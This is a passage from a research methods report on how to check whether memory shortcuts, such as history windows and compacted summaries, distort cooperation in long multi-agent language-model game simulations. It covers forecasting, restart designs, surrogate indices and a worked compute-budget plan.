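Yadav and colleagues' setting also favours stability. No resource can run out, an agent gains nothing by withholding information, and new tasks replace finished ones. As agents share information, later tasks become easier, if anything. An early mistake does much less lasting damage here than it would in a fishery or a feud. Thirty rounds is also still a short run. Llama 2 did not finish returning to full cooperation until after about round 50.

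## Checking a shortcut beyond the length of the baseline

A researcher who can run the baseline for only 50 rounds but wants to study 500 has several ways to learn about the other 450. Most of these methods assume something about how late rounds relate to the observed ones. The assumptions fail in different circumstances, so combining methods is more convincing than using any one alone.

### Predicting the gap, then checking it

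With nested horizons, the researcher measures the gap between shortcut and baseline over rounds 1 to 50, writes down a prediction for round 100, and then extends both runs to check it. If the prediction holds, the researcher can use rounds 1 to 100 to predict the gap at round 200. The method assumes that the gap will keep growing or levelling off as it has so far. The shortcut also has to be active in the first stage, so the researcher may need to force early compactions.

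A correct prediction is better evidence than agreement over a short period alone, but it may not distinguish between the possibilities that matter. Suppose the gap averages 2 points in rounds 1–25 and 3 points in rounds 26–50. It could be levelling off, with each block of 25 rounds adding half as much as the block before, or growing steadily by a point per block. The table shows what is needed to distinguish these two patterns with 80% power in an ordinary significance test, assuming that paired differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and that ten agents each add 500 tokens per round.

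| Rounds checked | Gap if it levels off | Gap if it keeps growing | Pairs needed | Baseline history tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76–100 | 3.75 points | 5 points | 2,010 | 50 billion |
| 176–200 | 4 | 9 | 125 | 12 billion |
| 476–500 | 4 | 21 | 11 | 7 billion |

Full-length runs take the least compute of these options, although each takes 25 times as much as a 100-round run. Doubling the horizon catches a gap that is growing fast but can easily miss one that is growing slowly.

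A group can also look settled for a long time and then change. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation eventually died out, but some populations first "pseudo converged" on partial cooperation for extended periods. Predictions made during such a period would stay accurate until cooperation collapsed.

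Nobody appears to have published a nested-horizon test of a shortcut with language-model agents. Yadav and colleagues ran their simulation at three lengths, and Yuan and colleagues extended GovSim tenfold, but neither group tested a shortcut or a forecast made in advance.

### Raising the fidelity step by step

A fidelity ladder replaces the missing baseline with a series of increasingly faithful shortcuts. The researcher runs the full 500 rounds with windows of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 rounds, or with summaries of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and looks for the point where the result stops changing. This assumes that the result would also stay the same if the agents were given even more of the history, up to all of it.

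*The Memory Curse* contains the best existing ladder for language-model agents, and it shows how extrapolating from a ladder can go wrong. In the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 92.8% of decisions with a two-round window, 100% with a ten-round window, and 12.6% with an 80-round window. A researcher who stopped at ten rounds might have concluded that the result had settled near full cooperation.

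Noise makes it harder to tell whether a result has settled. The standard deviation for Llama-4-Scout-17B reached 24 points at long history lengths. With three runs per window, the standard error is about 14 points, so two neighbouring windows could easily differ by 20 points by chance.

The longest windows in the ladder also use many tokens. In the 500-round example, a 160-round window already needs 54% of the tokens of a complete history. With prompt caching, the baseline may even cost less than runs with the longest windows. The ladder is most useful when the complete history would not fit into the model's context window.

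Results can match at every window length tested and still be wrong. An agent needs a window of at least 295 rounds to see in round 300 that its partner betrayed it in round 5. Every shorter window misses the betrayal, so a stable result across those windows is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to it.

Comparing different kinds of shortcut helps check results past the end of the baseline. If a window and a summary memory produce cooperation rates 12 points apart, at least one of them must be 6 or more points from the baseline rate, whatever that rate is, so they can't both be within a 5-point margin. Agreement between them is weaker evidence because both may have lost the same information, but it is stronger if the two shortcuts are known to err in opposite directions.

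### Switching memory late in a run

Researchers can test a shortcut in late rounds without comparing complete runs. For example, they can copy a baseline run at round 250 and continue one copy with full histories and the other with summaries. Both copies have the same past, so any systematic difference between them comes from the shortcut. Running the full-history copy to round 300, including the first 250 rounds, takes only 36% of the tokens of a 500-round run.

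This tests whether the shortcut disturbs an established group, but not how it would have affected the group while its norms were forming. The summary should be the one the shortcut would have produced by that point. The researcher can make it by replaying each scheduled compaction on the recorded transcript.

The opposite design starts from a shortcut run. At round 460, the researcher gives the agents complete histories and lets them play to round 500. These 40 rounds use about 96 million history tokens, compared with 624 million for a full baseline run. If cooperation then rises or falls sharply, full-history agents would not have stayed in the state that the shortcut reached.

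The main difficulty is that a shortcut run has no faithful full history to restore. Its log may contain every message and move, but agents with incomplete memories produced them. For example, an agent may have broken a promise in round 200 because its summary had omitted the promise. Given the whole transcript, the resumed agent sees the promise and the breach, and may react to a betrayal that would not have happened in a baseline run. The problem is worse with surrogate agents, which leave no reasoning or conversation, so the researcher has to invent some.

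Agreement after a restart is also limited evidence. For example, full-history agents might sustain high cooperation if they start with it but rarely reach it on their own. The restart would then show no difference, even though complete baseline runs would usually end in collapse.

Min and colleagues ran five-step continuations with and without a new summary, which is a small version of the midway switch, but they involved a single agent running errands. Nobody appears to have tried either design on cooperation in groups.

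### Equation-free methods

The chemical engineer I. G. Kevrekidis and his colleagues developed "equation-free" methods for a similar restart problem. These methods extract long-run behaviour from short bursts of a detailed simulation when nobody can write down equations for the group as a whole. Tsoumanis, Siettos and colleagues (2009), in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computations in Social Networks*, with Kevrekidis as a co-author, describe the procedure for simulated societies:

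1. Describe the group by a few averages, such as the cooperation rate and the fish stock.
2. Construct a detailed state for every agent that matches those averages. This is called lifting.
3. Run the detailed simulation for a short time.
4. Calculate the averages again, which is called restriction.

A researcher who knows how the averages change during a burst can save time in two ways. The first, which *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation* calls projective integration, is to extend the recent trend, jump ahead, and then start another burst. The second is to look for values of the averages that a burst leaves unchanged.

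For example, suppose one-round bursts take cooperation from 20% to 26% and from 80% to 74%. The straight line through these results is 0.1 + 0.8x, the rule used earlier for a population that settles at 50%. If the relation is linear, two short bursts, repeated often enough to average out the noise, can therefore locate the long-run level without a long run.

Tsoumanis and colleagues applied the method to 20,000 rule-based agents whose moods responded to news and to other agents. Depending on the network, the population had one, two or three stable average moods. The method can also find unstable balance points, which ordinary runs move away from. In a fishery, such a point could be the stock level that separates recovery from collapse.

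This works only if the chosen averages determine what happens next and other details soon stop mattering. As *Multiscale analysis of re-entrant production lines* explains, the short burst has to erase the arbitrary details introduced by lifting, and researchers should test whether different ways of lifting change the results. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Networks using Uncertainty Quantification Tools* (2015) notes that every agent needs a consistent state before the detailed simulation can resume after a jump.

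Language-model agents with complete histories are a poor fit because old details stay in their prompts and can keep affecting their behaviour. *The Memory Curse* replaced old rounds with invented cooperation, and behaviour changed substantially even though the latest rounds stayed the same.

A researcher could test whether the cooperation rate and stock contain enough information to jump ahead. They would write two histories with the same values for both, one with early defections and one with scattered defections, and let full-history agents continue from each. If the agents' behaviour stays different between the two runs, jumping ahead is unsafe. *Coarse Projective kMC Integration* notes that lifting, which means constructing a detailed state from summary values, is unnecessary when the detailed state is still available from the previous burst. This favours switching a real baseline run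 to the shortcut, because the agents in that run produced its histories.

### A few full-length baseline runs

A few baseline runs at the full horizon can expose a large late failure. If baseline groups survived 90% of the time, as the shortcut runs might suggest, the chance of two or more collapses in three baseline runs would be only 2.8%. Llama 2's late return to full cooperation was large enough that two or three games would probably have revealed it.

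They are much less useful for showing that the shortcut and the baseline behave the same. The table gives the highest plausible chance of collapse (the 95% upper limit) if no baseline run collapses. It also gives the width of the 90% interval for the difference in cooperation, assuming that each baseline run has a matching shortcut run and that the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points.

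| Full-length baseline runs | Collapse chance not ruled out | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | ±34 points |
| 5 | 45% | ±19 points |
| 10 | 26% | ±12 points |
| 29 | 10% | ±6 points |

Five pairs therefore can't establish equivalence within 10 points even if the observed difference is exactly zero.

Extra shortcut runs take little compute and make the comparison with the baseline more precise. If cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 14 points within each condition, the difference in mean rates has a standard error of 8.9 points with five runs of each kind, and 6.6 points with five baseline runs and 50 shortcut runs. Even a single baseline run can provide a warning. If it comes from the same distribution as 39 shortcut runs, its cooperation rate has only a 5% chance of being the highest or lowest of the 40.

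This method assumes that the few baseline runs are a fair sample, but it assumes nothing about later rounds. The sample isn't fair if a researcher stops making baseline runs once one looks reassuring. Fontana and colleagues' comparison of full and ten-round histories is the closest example with language models, though their games lasted 100 rounds and they could run 100 games in each condition.

### Planted events and known answers

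Researchers can test whether a specific memory survives the shortcut by planting an event early in the simulation. For example, they can make one agent betray another in round 5, give the victim a chance to trust the same agent in round 300, and compare the victim's choice with its choice in runs without the betrayal. The betrayal should have about the same effect under the shortcut as under full histories. If agents don't react under either condition, the event was too weak to test the shortcut.

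A betrayal changes the rounds that follow, so each version of the history needs its own run. A private promise that nobody mentions again takes less compute to test, because the researcher can insert it into a recorded history without changing the rounds in between, and then use a matched-context test at round 300. But this tests only whether the shortcut retains a fact that goes unmentioned, and events that matter to cooperation usually come up again.

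If even one 300-round history is too expensive, the researcher can force the same number of compactions in a shorter run and then test the event. Extrapolating from a single compaction is risky. In Salle and colleagues' programming sessions, the first summary kept about 69% of the rules against cheating. At that rate, fewer than 3% of the rules would have survived ten compactions, but about 36% did. Rules that survived the first summary were more likely to survive later ones.

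Goel and Zhu came closest to this test with language models, using scenarios that depended on earlier episodes, but they didn't run those scenarios with full transcripts. Akkil and colleagues built a platform that can stage events such as a rogue agent or a sudden shortage, which would allow the same test in a much richer setting.

Rule-based agents can serve as controls because researchers can calculate what they will do in round 500, or simulate it with little compute. Suppose an agent defects forever once its partner has defected, and its partner defects only in round 5. Given the complete history, the agent never cooperates again, but given only the last ten rounds, it resumes cooperating in round 16. This tests the simulation software and the history window without calling a language model.

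Rules with slow dynamics can test the forecasting methods themselves. If two players copy each other's last move but each makes the wrong move 1% of the time, their cooperation rate in round t is

½ + ½ · 0.98ᵗ

The rate is 83% in round 20, 68% in round 50 and 50% by round 300. A forecasting method that can't predict the 50% rate from the first 50 rounds of this game is unlikely to succeed with language models. The statistical tool that Blando and colleagues used can also estimate long-run averages for such simulations when no formula exists.

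Game theorists have worked out many suitable rules. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) calculates the payoffs for every pairing of strategies that need at most two internal states, allowing for mistakes. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies strategies that respond to an opponent's last n moves. Such a strategy can break if the window is shorter than n, but a longer window does not affect it.

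Playing a language model against rule-based opponents can also test whether it plays sensibly in round 500, when no baseline reaches that far. But the test checks only whether play is correct, so passing it doesn't show that play matches the baseline. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 passed such a test with a ten-round window but failed it with the full history.

Rule-based opponents can't replace groups of language models, though. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the reformatted personality description shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against rule-based opponents and 75.2 points when two copies of the model played each other. With DeepSeek V3.2, the effect was smaller between two copies than against rule-based opponents.

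### Forecasting from early outcomes

Economists and technology companies often need to estimate a treatment's long-term effect before they can observe it. The simplest approach multiplies the short-run effect by a conversion factor, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate". In this literature, a surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later one, and is unrelated to surrogate agents.

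Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements. They use one set of data to learn how early outcomes predict the late outcome, and a separate experiment to measure how the treatment changes the early outcomes. In the simplest, linear case,

late effect = γ₁ · (effect on early outcome 1) + γ₂ · (effect on early outcome 2) + …

Suppose an index estimated from long runs gives a weight of 0.6 to the cooperation rate in rounds 41–50 and −0.5 to the share of those rounds with retaliation. If a shortcut raises early cooperation by 4 points and lowers retaliation by 6 points, the index predicts that the shortcut will raise late cooperation by 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.4 points.

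This requires two assumptions beyond a properly randomized experiment. One is comparability, which means that early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both data sets. But the only feasible long runs may be shortcut runs, and early outcomes could predict late ones differently when agents have full histories.

Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes. A shortcut almost certainly violates this because it keeps changing what agents remember after the early period. If this continuing influence changes late cooperation by at most c points among runs that look alike early on, and comparability holds, then the forecast is off by at most c points. Researchers can't determine c from the data, so they have to justify a value for it.

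*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles continuing treatments by chaining predictions from one interval to the next. This method could suit a simulation with a fixed history window better than it suits the baseline, whose prompts keep growing.

Surrogate indices have sometimes worked well outside simulations. Athey and colleagues tested theirs on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They learned the weights from other sites and came close to the long-run effects using only outcomes from the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller. However, the nine-year average includes those six quarters, so a sixth of the target was already in the data.

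After the first month, the estimates in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) became indistinguishable from the effects on actual 18-month revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of faster testing probably outweighs the loss of reliability. Accepting that tradeoff is reasonable for a company that makes many decisions, but it does not validate a particular forecast.

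The forecast can even have the wrong sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox" in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. A shortcut that makes agents forgiving could similarly raise early cooperation but later leave the group open to exploitation.

### Simulating learning past the data

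A learning model forecasts late behaviour by describing how players change with experience. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) fitted one to each participant in experiments with repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, mostly 30 games of four or eight rounds. In the model, a person starts with beliefs about which strategies others use, updates them after each game, and chooses strategies with higher expected payoffs, with some noise. The model has 11 parameters per person for the short games and 15 for the long ones.

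Embrey and colleagues then simulated 1,000 games. In the eight-round treatment with payoffs most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience. Cooperation was much lower in later rounds: by the thousandth game, it was 20% in round 4 and 1% in round 8. It was generally still declining, but they acknowledged that it might eventually level off above zero.

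Economists have used similar models to simulate games that end after a random number of rounds. Cooperation in these simulations can fall almost to zero or rise to nearly 100%, depending on the payoffs and the chance of another round.

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an unusually long experiment. The 94 people who completed it played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. At first, players defected in earlier and earlier rounds, as in shorter experiments, which had led researchers to predict that cooperation would eventually disappear. But cooperation stopped declining after about seven days, and roughly 40% of players kept cooperating until their partner defected.

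At 20 games a day, seven days is about 140 games. A 30-game experiment would have ended on the second day, when cooperation was still declining. A single session would also have missed the effect of overnight breaks. Cooperation was higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before, by 17.2 points in round 9 and 13.6 points in round 10.

Mao and colleagues used different payoffs, longer games and people recruited online, so their results are not a clean test of Embrey and colleagues' model. They also identified stability partly from non-significant changes between days, which a slow drift could produce too. But two other measures levelled off at about the same time, so there is good evidence that the decline at least slowed sharply.

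For language-model agents, the equivalent is to fit surrogate agents to the first 50 rounds and run them to round 500. This assumes the fitted rule still describes the agents after they have far more experience. Nobody appears to have tested how well such a forecast, or a surrogate index, predicts whether a shortcut preserves late cooperation.

### A worked plan with five billion tokens

Suppose a study uses ten agents that each add 500 tokens per round for 500 rounds. The shortcut compacts each agent's history to 2,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000, which happens five times. The budget is 5 billion history tokens, which eight full-length baseline runs would use up.

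The shortcut runs suggest that about 75% of decisions in rounds 401–500 are cooperative, and the study claims that cooperation remains the majority choice. An error of 10 points would leave that claim intact, so the researcher sets the equivalence margin at 10 points before making any comparison. The budget then divides as follows, including the tokens read to write summaries:

| Part of the plan | Amount | History tokens |
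|---|---|---|
| 50-round pairs with five forced compactions | 80 pairs | 664 million |
| Full-length baseline runs | 4 | 2,495 million |
| Full-length shortcut runs | 8 | 1,016 million |
| Baseline runs switched to the shortcut at round 400 | 8 copies, 2 per run | 221 million |
| Shortcut runs resumed with full histories at round 460 | 6 | 575 million |
| Total | | 4,971 million |

The researcher runs the rule-based controls first because they use no tokens, and then the short pairs, with compaction at 6,500 tokens so that it happens five times within 50 rounds. In 40 of the pairs, the researcher makes one agent defect in round 5. The outcome measured is cooperation in rounds 41–50, and these 40 pairs and the other 40 must each pass an equivalence test (TOST). If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and the shortcut has no effect, each test has about 86% power, and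 the chance of passing both is about three in four.

The researcher uses the rest of the budget only if the short pairs pass. No prompt identifies the final round. The four full-length baseline runs also allow a nested-horizon check, in which the researcher records predictions from the first 100 rounds before looking at later ones. If cooperation has a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, comparing four baseline runs with eight shortcut runs gives a 90% interval of about 16 points either side of the estimated difference. The late segments come from only four baseline runs and six shortcut runs, so they can reveal a large difference but are unlikely to establish equivalence.

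| Outcome | Claim it would license |
|---|---|
| The short pairs put the difference outside the margin | The shortcut changes cooperation. The researcher should redesign it, with 4.3 billion tokens still available. |
| The interval from the short pairs crosses the margin | No claim yet. The researcher needs more short pairs. |
| Both groups pass, but the response to the planted defection clearly changes | Average cooperation is equivalent over 50 rounds. The shortcut is unsuitable for studying retaliation or forgiveness. |
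| The short pairs pass, but the late segments clearly differ | Equivalence holds over 50 rounds with five compactions. Late results describe only agents that use the shortcut. |
| The late segments agree, but the full-length runs clearly differ | The difference probably builds up earlier in the run. Late results again describe only agents that use the shortcut. |
| All comparisons agree | Equivalence within 10 points holds over 50 rounds with five compactions. In rounds 401–500, the data rule out only differences beyond the 90% interval, or about 16 points if the averages match. |

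Even in the last case, if none of the four baseline runs collapsed, the chance of collapse could still plausibly be as high as 53%. Showing that the shortcut is equivalent to the baseline within 10 points for rounds 401–500 would take about 35 full-length pairs of runs, or 26 billion tokens, which is more than five times the budget.
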